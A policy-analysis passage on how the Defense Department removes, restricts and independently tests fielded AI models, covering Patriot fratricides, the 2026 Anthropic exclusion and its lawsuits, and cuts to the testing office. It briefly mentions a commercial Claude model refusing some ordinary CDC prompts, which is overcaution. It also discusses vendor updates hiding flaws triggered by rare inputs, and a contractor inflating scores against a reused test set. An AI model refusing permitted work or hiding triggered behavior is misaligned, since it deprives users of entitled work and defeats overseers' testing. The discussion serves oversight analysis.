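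| Secretary orders removal | Security, policy or a contract dispute | The whole Department stops using the model | Section 113 of Title 10; supply chain laws | No |
| Vendor ends access | A dispute, or the end of a contract | A hosted service stops, or new versions no longer arrive | The contract | No |
| Congress restricts funds | Any concern that wins enough votes | The Department cannot spend the money on the system | The Constitution's appropriations clause | No, but it can |

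The program office can revert a model to an earlier version. Of the ways to restrict or withdraw a fielded model, this is the most closely tied to the model's accuracy. It works only if someone has kept the earlier version and that version still runs with the current sensors. The Department of Defense's AI manual requires testers to support such reversions.

Congress usually restricts purchases rather than use. In 2022, an operational test of the Army's IVAS headset, Microsoft's augmented-reality goggles, found that many soldiers suffered headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress responded by refusing the Army's request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 sets in fiscal 2023 and providing $40 million to develop a better version. The Army could still use the sets it already owned. A funding limit on an AI model would have the same weakness unless Congress also barred spending on operating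 it.

### Network authorization

DoD Instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), sets out how an authorizing official decides whether a system may run on a Department network.

The system's owner first rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, then chooses security controls to match, such as encryption, access rules and activity logs. An assessor checks whether the controls work and lists the remaining weaknesses. The official weighs those weaknesses against the mission's need for the system, then grants permission, grants it with conditions or denies it. If the official denies or withdraws permission for a system already in use, its operators must shut it down or disconnect it.

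The official traditionally reviewed a system every few years. Under a continuous authorization, which the Department introduced in 2022, permission lasts as long as the system's owner can show that its defenses still work. In September 2025 the Department announced a successor to the whole framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which also deals with cyber risk but relies more on automation and constant monitoring.

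Continuous monitoring tracks newly discovered software flaws, missing patches, configuration changes, unusual access and signs of intrusion. In this process, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the system or its data. A model can meet that standard and still produce wrong results, as the hypothetical vehicle finder illustrates.

| Event | What security monitoring would reveal | What happens to recall |
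|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the model file | Probably the switch, because the file no longer matches the approved one | Unknown |
| The contractor installs an approved update | An authorized change | It may rise or fall |
| The brigade moves from desert to snow | Nothing | It falls from 81 to 54 percent |

In snow, the model misses 46 of every 100 vehicles, but the monitoring dashboard stays green. The model file is identical to the one the official approved, and every control still works.

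The official can also remove a model that units need. Suppose the server that runs the vehicle finder has a serious flaw that the contractor cannot patch for a month. Disconnecting the server would halve the number of vehicles that the brigade's short-staffed analysts find in the snow, but leaving it connected might let an enemy see what the brigade sees. To weigh those harms properly, the official needs performance data that the security process does not collect.

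Nothing prevents the Department from gathering such data at the same time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that cloud providers and the Department ran security tests and independent evaluations of each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. The evaluators gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not perform or supervise the evaluation.

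### Military airworthiness

An airworthiness authority can ground an aircraft even if the program office and the units want to keep flying it. On 29 November 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard. A week later, after early findings suggested a possible mechanical failure, Naval Air Systems Command grounded every variant of the aircraft in the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. It cleared the Osprey to fly again on 8 March 2024, after about three months of analysis and changes to maintenance and flight procedures.

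A flight clearance specifies the configuration in which crews may fly an aircraft and the limits they must observe. Engineers outside the program office issue it. In the Navy, they work for Naval Air Systems Command. In the Air Force, the technical airworthiness authority is in the engineering directorate of the Life Cycle Management Center. The Army's own engineers issue its airworthiness releases. A program manager who changes the aircraft beyond what the clearance covers needs a new clearance.

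This arrangement is strong because an aircraft may not fly without a valid clearance, and the program office has to persuade the engineers to grant one. By contrast, an AI model that passes its first test normally stays in use until somebody persuades an official to remove it.

Airworthiness rules apply to software. The Department's handbook of certification criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, has a chapter on computer systems, and engineers examine whether a software fault could make the crew lose control. The rules have already covered AI that flies an aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the research agency DARPA and the Air Force let AI agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Software can therefore be updated often and still be cleared for flight, at least on a test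 aircraft where a pilot can take over.

The vehicle finder is different because it only draws boxes on video. An airworthiness engineer would check whether its computer overheats, interferes with the radio or drains the drone's battery. The model could miss every vehicle without making the drone unsafe to fly. If the Army used the same model to steer the drone around obstacles, an error could cause a crash, and the engineers would have reason to examine its accuracy. Platforms such as Maven, which run on ordinary computers, have no equivalent of a flight clearance.

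### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot losses during the invasion of Iraq are an early example of commanders having to restrict an automated system during a war. Patriot is an Army air defense system that tracks objects in the air by radar and classifies them by computer. It can recommend a launch to the crew or fire automatically.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's operators chose to fire. Two days later, a Patriot radar was tracking an American F-16 when the F-16's pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had identified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

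#### Who could change the rules

During the war, the operational chain of command could restrict Patriot, but the program office and the testers could not. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who commanded the coalition's air forces, was also the area air defense commander, responsible for the rules under which air defense units engaged targets. The Army's air and missile defense command directed the batteries. The public summaries of the later inquiries do not identify an officer who ordered a particular change between the first shootdown and the last, so the exact decision remains unclear.

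The third incident also shows how a partial restriction can fail. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery's launchers were on standby, so they could not fire, but its computer was still in automatic mode. When a headquarters officer saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, the computer fired. Putting the launchers on standby had not changed what the computer would do once they were ready.

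#### What the inquiries found

The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado loss in 2004. The board found several causes:

- The computer's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not answer the battery's electronic challenge.
- The battery was operating on its own, without its full communications equipment.
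- The crew had trained to recognize generic threats, but not to spot false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary, reviewed all the incidents. It judged the system's defense against ballistic missiles a substantial success. However, the crews operated Patriot largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

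Those numbers make even a rare mistake important. Suppose a system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms, a problem that a test against missiles alone would not reveal. If it also detected all nine real missiles, almost a third of the 13 objects it labeled as missiles would be friendly aircraft.

The Board also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that exercises had exposed this dangerous fault before the war. No one had repaired the system or restricted its use in time.

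The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which required changes to software, displays and training. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, had meanwhile asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the crews because he was worried about a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory's team, under the psychologist John Hawley, recommended training crews to supervise the system more actively and reconsidering which tasks to automate. Hawley argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

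### The order to stop using Anthropic's models

In February 2026 the President and the Secretary of Defense ordered the Department to stop using Claude, but not because it had failed a test. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. In June 2025 Claude received clearance to handle data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. A month later the Chief Digital and AI Officer's office awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

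That autumn the Department and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Department wanted terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced the main orders in its August decision, and the later dates come from court records.

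| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Secretary Hegseth | Gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Department's terms |
| 26 February | Anthropic | Refused |
| 27 February | President Trump | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department and some others to phase it out |
| 27 February | Secretary Hegseth | Ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it |
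| 3 March | Secretary Hegseth | Made the formal designation under two separate laws |
| 5 March | Chief Information Officer | Told the Department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | District court in California | Blocked the February orders and the designation under one law |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to pause the designation under the other law |
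| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the exclusion under the second law |
| 13 October | Anthropic | Asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

#### The government's case

Trump and Hegseth gave their reasons in social media posts. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service. Hegseth wrote that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

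Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, set out the formal grounds in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had sought an approval role in operational decisions, had become hostile in the press and had questioned how the military used Claude during active operations. He later explained the claim about an approval role in a statement to the court, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the company's limits.

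One can worry about dependence on Anthropic without believing it would commit sabotage. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. His organization, the America First Policy Institute, supported the government's side. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche similarly wrote, in a post quoted by MeriTalk, that operational control belongs to the President and the Department, "not a tech company".

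#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Amodei said publicly that the Department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

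In court, Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for speaking out. It also denied having the technical means to interfere, giving evidence that once it hands a finished model to the Department or a contractor, it cannot view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its restrictions on use were contract terms that it had no technical way to enforce.

#### Could the vendor interfere?

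The government largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. In his statement of 17 March, Michael warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a new version with hidden flaws.

The court answered that the Department tests each new model before using it, and that the government had not explained why this testing would miss a problem. Testers cannot try every input, though, so they might well miss a hidden behavior that only a rare input triggers. But the same worry applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the government's distrust of the company as the main difference.

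Michael's memo also mentioned drift, meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The court accepted that a deployed Claude model is static and cannot change on its own, which answers the concern that Anthropic could quietly retrain it in place. A static model can still drift under new conditions, but removing one vendor would not prevent that.

A vendor has more power over a fielded model when it hosts the model or builds refusals into it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. A military unit with a similar product could lose a function without anyone in the Department deciding to withdraw it.

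#### How the phase-out worked

In the memo, the Chief Information Officer ordered every part of the Department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks and from the lists offices use to buy technology, and extended the ban to defense contracts. The 180-day removal period ended around the beginning of September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates the memo a day later, 6 March, and adds that the removal was to happen as soon as practical within that period.

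Meanwhile Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying its services for up to six months, so the Department was relying on a company it had just declared a security risk. An immediate shutdown could have disrupted operations, because US forces were at war with Iran by the day after the order and Central Command was using Claude with Maven. But a six-month phase-out would have been hard to defend if officials had believed the model was about to fail.

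Replacing a model also creates new testing work. An office that used Claude would have to switch to another model, which might make different mistakes. Neither the President's order nor Hegseth's required anyone to compare Claude's replacement with Claude. A requirement to retest when the original contractor updates its model might not apply either, since the change came from a political decision.

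#### What the courts decided

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin considered the February orders and the designation under section 3252 of Title 10. That section concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin's injunction of 26 March blocked the orders, but it neither required the Department to use Claude nor stopped it from moving to other suppliers.

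In her final decision, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a fair process before punishing it. She also found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The Department had broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary. It used an assessment from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Lin rejected one constitutional claim about the President's powers and some claims against particular agencies.

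The evidence of inconsistency was considerable. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that other agencies were starting to use it.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found that the Department had "ample support" for treating the continued integration of Claude as a national security risk covered by the act. It also concluded that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the act and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's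 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In an earlier order, the same judges declined to manage how the Department obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict". They weighed that interest against what they saw as a fairly contained financial risk to one company. This reasoning makes it hard for any vendor to get a court to quickly halt a wartime removal, even if the vendor later wins its case.

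Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably do so, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

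For now the exclusion under the 2018 act stands, so Anthropic cannot supply Claude for the Department's covered systems. But the California ruling struck down the much broader ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the orders that other agencies had issued. Neither court held that the Department must keep a model that works well, and Lin described the Department as "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor. The lawsuits concern how far the Secretary may go in punishing a supplier, and they barely affect the power to stop using its product.

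### The House proposal for AI incidents

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, proposed in May 2026, would link reports of poor performance to restrictions on use. None of the mechanisms above does this for AI models generally. The section would require prompt reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities to one official chosen by the Secretary.

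An incident is an event in which an AI system does one of four things:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm

The third part of the definition would cover a large drop in the vehicle finder's recall, even if no accident followed. The fourth would cover near misses, so a Patriot battery that labeled a friendly aircraft as a missile would have to report the error even if it held its fire.

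The official would then sort each report according to the response it needs.

| Response needed | What the section would require |
|---|---|
| Local | No particular action |
| Program-level | The official coordinates any responses that the Secretary considers appropriate, such as retesting or limits on deployment |
| Department-wide | The same, plus a written plan to correct the problem and proof that any planned mitigations are in place before operational use continues |

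The rule for department-wide incidents comes closest to a flight clearance. Suppose several commands report that a new model on GenAI.mil makes up orders, and the plan calls for a filter and a warning to users. The Department would have to confirm that both were working before letting staff continue to use the model for operations.

The official's choice of category would therefore matter a great deal, but the section gives no criteria for it. If the official treated the vehicle finder's winter failure as a local problem in Europe, a brigade in Alaska could keep relying on the same model. The requirement for proof applies only to mitigations "if any" in the plan, so a plan with none would leave nothing to validate. The section also does not specify who must validate the mitigations, so the program office or the contractor might end up checking its own repair.

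The program would also have to provide timely access to relevant system logs and model information. From 2027 to 2031, the Secretary would report to Congress each year on the number of incidents, recurring risks and corrective actions. Section 1513 of the same bill would require separate reports twice a year on which systems the Department had approved, restricted or suspended under its new policy on AI in decisions about force. But that section expressly allows current operations to continue while the Department writes the policy.

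Neither section 1501 nor the bill's 30-day goal for deploying AI had become law by early December 2026, and Congress could still change or remove section 1501. Until Congress enacts that section, a report that a fielded model is performing badly does not by itself oblige anyone to stop using the model.

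## What keeps the evaluators independent?

Testers usually can't stop a unit from using a system, so their influence depends on their reports. The people who want the system can weaken a report by shaping the test, leaving it short of money or data, delaying the result, or keeping the result from the officials who decide. Law and policy prevent some of this, but the law mostly protects the test director and gives less protection to the service test agencies that do most of the testing.

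### The director's line to the Secretary and Congress

Congress created the director's post in September 1983, after the Senate had backed it by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The failures of the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York gun had convinced Congress that the services should not be the only judges of their own weapons. An early version of the law had the director report to the Secretary of Defense "directly, without intervening review or approval". Congress removed that sentence in 1993, according to the amendment notes on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. A year later it added a narrower right, still in force, that lets the director give views to the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary without any other official's approval.

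The director's right to speak without approval deals with the most obvious pressure, though it doesn't settle who supervises the director. Suppose an under secretary has promised that the hypothetical vehicle finder will reach Europe by spring, and the test goes badly. If the director needed the under secretary's approval to speak, the under secretary could hold the findings for "further review" until the brigade already had the system.

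The director and the director's staff are also independent of the two under secretaries who oversee acquisition and research, and of every other office responsible for acquisition. The director may advise on developmental testing but not take responsibility for it, so the office should never have to evaluate its own work.

The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, "without regard to political affiliation", and may remove the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The statute in PolicyRisk doesn't require the reasons to be good, so this rule does more to prevent a quiet dismissal than an unfair one. The director must also comply with any congressional committee's request for information about operational testing. A committee worried about an AI upgrade can therefore ask about it even if the program is not on the oversight list.

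### Reports that the services cannot edit

By 31 January each year, the director must send a report on the previous year's testing to the Secretary, the two under secretaries, the service secretaries and Congress, all at the same time, so no official gets a chance to soften it before Congress reads it. The services may comment on a draft, but the director sets the deadline, prints their comments in an appendix and can publish without them if they are late.

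The report must also assess any waivers of test requirements and departures from approved test strategies. If the Army ignored a retest trigger in the vehicle finder's approved strategy, Congress should learn of it from this report.

Publishing the reports also makes it harder to settle bad news privately. A committee can read a classified report, but soldiers, reporters and voters can't. The Department had restricted access to the reports before 2026. After the September 2001 attacks, it kept them off its public website for a time, although reporters could still get printed copies, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In early 2022, Breaking Defense reported, the office moved many performance details into a "controlled unclassified" version that only defense officials and lawmakers could read.

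Congress responded in December 2022 with an amendment. Whenever the director sends Congress a classified or controlled report, the director must now send a version that anyone may handle at the same time. The amendment sets no minimum for what the open version must contain, so a director could comply with one that includes very little.

### Distance from the supplier and the buyer

For major programs, section 4171 in the U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* bars the contractor's employees from operational tests, with the exception already described for people who would support the system in combat. Otherwise, engineers who know which inputs confuse their model could steer the analysts around its weak spots or fix faults as they appeared.

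AI makes that exception harder to limit. If the contractor will retrain the vehicle finder every month for as long as the Army owns it, the Army could argue that the contractor's engineers are part of the system's normal support and so belong in the test. The testers would then need to record everything the engineers changed. Otherwise, they could not tell how the model performs without that help.

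The same section stops a buyer from providing too little equipment for a test. For a major program, the test director decides how many articles the service must procure for operational testing, and for other new systems the test agency decides. This works well for missiles, because testers who get three missiles when they need twelve can't learn much about reliability. A model costs almost nothing to copy, so AI testers are likely to run short of labeled images and records from real operations rather than copies. Section 4171 gives them no comparable power to set the amount of data.

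The U.S. Code also bars the director from paying for advice on testing a system from anyone who helped develop, produce or test it for the Department. A company that labeled the vehicle finder's training images could not normally help the director judge the model. The director may waive the ban after finding in writing that the adviser will be impartial, but the Department's inspector general reviews every waiver. The ban applies only to the director's contracts, so it doesn't restrict the AI office when it hires a company to build tests for chatbots.

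The service test agencies sit outside the chain that buys the system, so a program manager can't promote, reassign or discipline a tester who finds a fault. The service chief can still pressure them. The test director's separate analysis is the main check on that pressure, but only for programs on the oversight list.

### Test data that the developer has not seen

The independent test dataset stops a developer from training on the test images, but it wears out with use. Suppose the contractor submits 20 retrained versions of the vehicle finder in a year, and each of them would find 80 percent of vehicles in the long run. The testers run every version on the same 100 withheld vehicles and tell the contractor each score. The standard deviation of a score is:

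√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87 percent. The contractor will offer that version, although it is no better than the other 19. Successive versions usually share many mistakes, so the exaggeration would probably be smaller. A bigger dataset also reduces it. With 1,000 vehicles, the best score would typically be about 82 percent.

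In this example, the contractor got a flattering result from the scores alone, without seeing any of the images. Testers can limit the problem by telling the developer only whether a version passed or failed, and by reserving a second set of images for versions that might be fielded. Both steps reduce what the developer learns from each test, which is a drawback because fast feedback is the main appeal of continuous testing.

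### Can testers join early and stay independent?

GAO has criticized the Department for bringing testers in too late. In a December 2025 report quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, GAO found that the Department's test policies "do not consistently reflect leading practices". One of those practices is to "involve testers early". GAO found it largely missing from the policies for major programs and the middle tier, which together account for most weapons acquisition spending. GAO made 13 recommendations, and Warren's office stated in an August 2026 letter that the Department and the services had addressed none of them.

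Early involvement is particularly useful for AI. Testers who join the vehicle finder's team in its first months can insist that the drone save a sample of unmarked video, so that somebody can measure recall later. If they arrive after the contractor finishes the software, adding that feature may take a year. Early testers can also reuse trustworthy data from development and keep the field test for questions that need real troops. If the contractor releases a new version every month, testers who wait for a finished product will always be evaluating an old version.

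The objection to involving testers early is that those who help shape a system acquire a stake in it. A tester who approved the training images in March may be slow to conclude in November that they were the wrong ones. Early testers also depend on the program office for data and meeting invitations, so they have a reason to avoid conflict with it. These pressures can soften a verdict even if nobody acts dishonestly. A tester who suggests improvements may also reveal what the final test will contain.

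Supporters of early involvement can reply that the testers who advise a program need not be the ones who evaluate it. The test agency could assign one team to the program and another to the final evaluation, and withhold the second dataset from both the contractor and the first team. The law already sets a similar limit on the test director, who may advise on developmental testing but not run it. A tester who stays away until the end may be impartial but have no record of how the model has changed, and so have little to judge.

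The reply is persuasive if there are enough testers. An agency with 30 people who understand machine learning can split them into two teams, but an agency with four probably can't. When testers are involved early, their independence therefore depends partly on staffing.

Amy Henninger, the current director of DOT&E, took office on 23 March 2026. She has a doctorate in computer engineering with an emphasis on AI and once advised the office on software and cybersecurity, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, she called for the office's input to be "integral from the beginning of programs" and for developmental and operational testing to be more closely integrated. She also promised "a clear separation" from the offices that buy weapons and said she would not let them influence her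 oversight decisions.

Those promises are compatible with each other, but they are harder to reconcile with Henninger's proposal for a new way of working "focused on accelerating advantage beyond merely validating programs". An office that judges itself partly by how quickly programs advance has a reason not to want bad results from its own tests. According to MeriTalk's *DOD OT&E nominee calls for tech modernization on testing*, she did tell the committee that testing must be "both independent and rigorous" as well as agile.

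The director's new duty to support the acquisition system's objectives pushes the office in the same direction. The fiscal 2026 act left the older guarantee of independence intact, but a Secretary could invoke the new duty against a director whose demands were delaying a program.

### The cuts of May 2025

The legal safeguards protect what the director may say more than the size of the director's staff. On 27 May 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, "with no more than one" senior executive, and 15 military personnel. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) put all the office's senior executives on administrative leave immediately. Contracting officers had seven days to end work by the office's contractors. Hegseth also named an acting director, Carroll Quade, previously the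 Navy's deputy for test and evaluation. Quade knew the subject well, but he now had to judge tests by the service he had just left.

#### The Department's reasons

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The claim of redundancy has some basis, because the director's staff give a second opinion on tests that the services run and evaluate first. But Congress wanted that second opinion in 1983, so some repetition is part of the design. Most of a $300 million saving would also have to come from something other than civilian salaries. Even at $250,000 per job, cutting 96 civilian jobs would have saved only $24 million.

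The Department later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had taken part in the review, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross. They wrote that by May 2026 the Department had still not given Congress an analysis that justified the cuts.

#### How many people did the office lose?

Sources disagree about the size of the office before the cuts because they count different things. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* gives 94 employees and compares them with the planned total of 45 civilians and service members, so the 94 probably includes military staff. The letter cites 126 authorized civilian positions from GAO's briefing slides. A table in the same GAO report lists civilian positions by area, totaling 89.

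| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The remaining gap, between 89 and 126, is harder to explain. The larger figure may include people in the office's subordinate organizations, some of whom the memo sent back to the services. The office was down to 30 civilian positions in June 2025, a loss of 66 percent from the smaller figure or 76 percent from the larger. If the 94 employees included military staff, the planned cut to civilian and military staff combined was 52 percent.

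By January 2026 the office had regained 15 civilian positions, which brought it to half of the 89. Some authorized positions may have been vacant, so the number of people at work may have been lower. The cyber program was almost back to its old size, but land warfare, the area most relevant to a system like the vehicle finder, had 5 positions instead of 19.

#### Fewer programs, but more for each person

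The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, a fall of 35 percent. POGO counts a drop from 251 to 152, and Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* also gives 152 for the new list. The counts may differ because the office issues lists at irregular intervals and they come from different dates, or because the public versions leave out classified programs. On either count, the office dropped more than 90 programs. GAO found that several factors contributed to the decisions to drop programs, so staff cuts may not explain all of them.

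The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. Before the cuts, the four warfare areas had 62 civilian positions for 265 programs, or about 4 programs for each position. In June 2025 they had 17 positions for the 173 programs on that year's list, or about 10 for each position. By January 2026 the ratio was about 6, still some 45 percent above the level before the cuts. These are rough averages, because some positions are administrative and some programs need far more attention than others.

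Action officers, the staff who follow individual programs, told GAO that the office had assigned them more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". These officers have an interest in a larger office, but they are also best placed to notice what it has stopped checking.

They also lost access to much of the evidence for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed the Department's raw test data under contract, and the memo ended that support. The evaluators had a legal right to all the Department's records but could not use many of them because the institute ran the repository. GAO asked whether the Department should build its own repository. Staff who worked on classified programs also had trouble finding secure rooms.

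The loss of senior staff may be less visible but just as important. The office's deputy directors had been senior executives, which put them "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs, as GAO wrote in a passage quoted in the letter. Action officers a grade lower have since taken over their role. A general who is told that a test is inadequate may find it easier to say no to an action officer than to a deputy director with the same facts. The deputies had also given the office continuity across administrations.

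The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of middle-tier programs. However, Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that only 15 of roughly 110 of these efforts (about 14 percent) were on the oversight list in February 2026. The law already exempts this pathway from the initial operational test.

#### Did the cuts make equipment less safe?

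Former officials disagreed. One former senior defense official told Defense One that less-safe equipment was an unlikely result, because the services have strong testing organizations of their own. The official thought a change in testing standards would be more worrying, but the memo did not appear to make one.

That reassurance has weakened since May 2025. Section 218 removed the initial test for new software programs, and Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treats testing as a possible "blocker". Warren and Norcross also asked how the Department had accounted for cuts to the services' own test capabilities. If the services are losing testers too, the argument that they can fill the gap is much weaker.

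The letter quotes another former official, who served under Trump and expected that "a couple of handfuls of people" would leave the office without the resources for its legal duties. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, defended the office's "vital, legally mandated role" at a hearing covered in Breaking Defense's *Senators question path ahead for culled Pentagon weapons testing office* (2025). Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, found it "suspicious" that the Department gutted the office before proposing a $1.5 trillion budget, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The timing doesn't establish a motive, but a bigger weapons budget creates more work for a testing office.

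### What section 904 protects

Congress responded to the cuts with section 904 of the fiscal 2026 act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director's duties and allows the director to use federally funded research centers. The Institute for Defense Analyses runs such a center, so the director now has a clear legal basis for the kind of help the memo had cut off.

Section 904 also bars the Secretary from closing, merging, moving or weakening seven of the office's programs until 30 September 2027. They include the Cyber Assessment Program, the Joint Test and Evaluation Program and a group that estimates the effects of munitions, but none is specifically for AI. The Secretary, acting through the director, can waive the ban for one program at a time after sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days.

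The cyber program had 9 of its 10 positions back within weeks of the act's passage. The freeze may have helped, but GAO does not attribute the recovery to it.

The funding duty is harder to enforce. Congress required a "sufficient" request but gave no number, so a Secretary who thinks 30 civilians are enough can claim to have met the duty. Warren and Norcross read GAO's audit as evidence that the Department was not meeting it. GAO reported that the office was still analyzing its workload in June 2026. Until that analysis is finished, neither side can say with much confidence how many people the work needs.

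The House defense bill for fiscal 2027, which is not yet law, addresses two of these problems. The version the House Armed Services Committee reported in June has one section on deputy directors of operational testing and another on a repository for test data.

### What the cuts mean for AI

The evidence of lost capacity is strong, but it concerns weapon programs in general. GAO does not single out AI in its summary or staffing tables. No critic names an AI system that reached troops with a fault because the director's office was too small to catch it. The shorter oversight list is not direct evidence either, because a list of program names doesn't show which programs contain AI models or how often those models change.

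The office's coverage of AI was also limited before the cuts. In 2024, when the office was fully staffed, its AI manual left out generative models. Its powers are better suited to weapons than to shared platforms, so more action officers alone would not have led to an operational test of GenAI.mil.

Still, a staff shortage probably affects AI more than most equipment. A new howitzer needs close attention around its main test and less afterward, but a model that changes every month needs it continuously. If an action officer has six programs that each update monthly, that makes 72 updates a year. In about 220 working days, the officer could give each update roughly three days, with no time for anything else. With about four programs, the old level, each update could get between four and five days. Many programs don't update monthly, but the Department wants more of them to.

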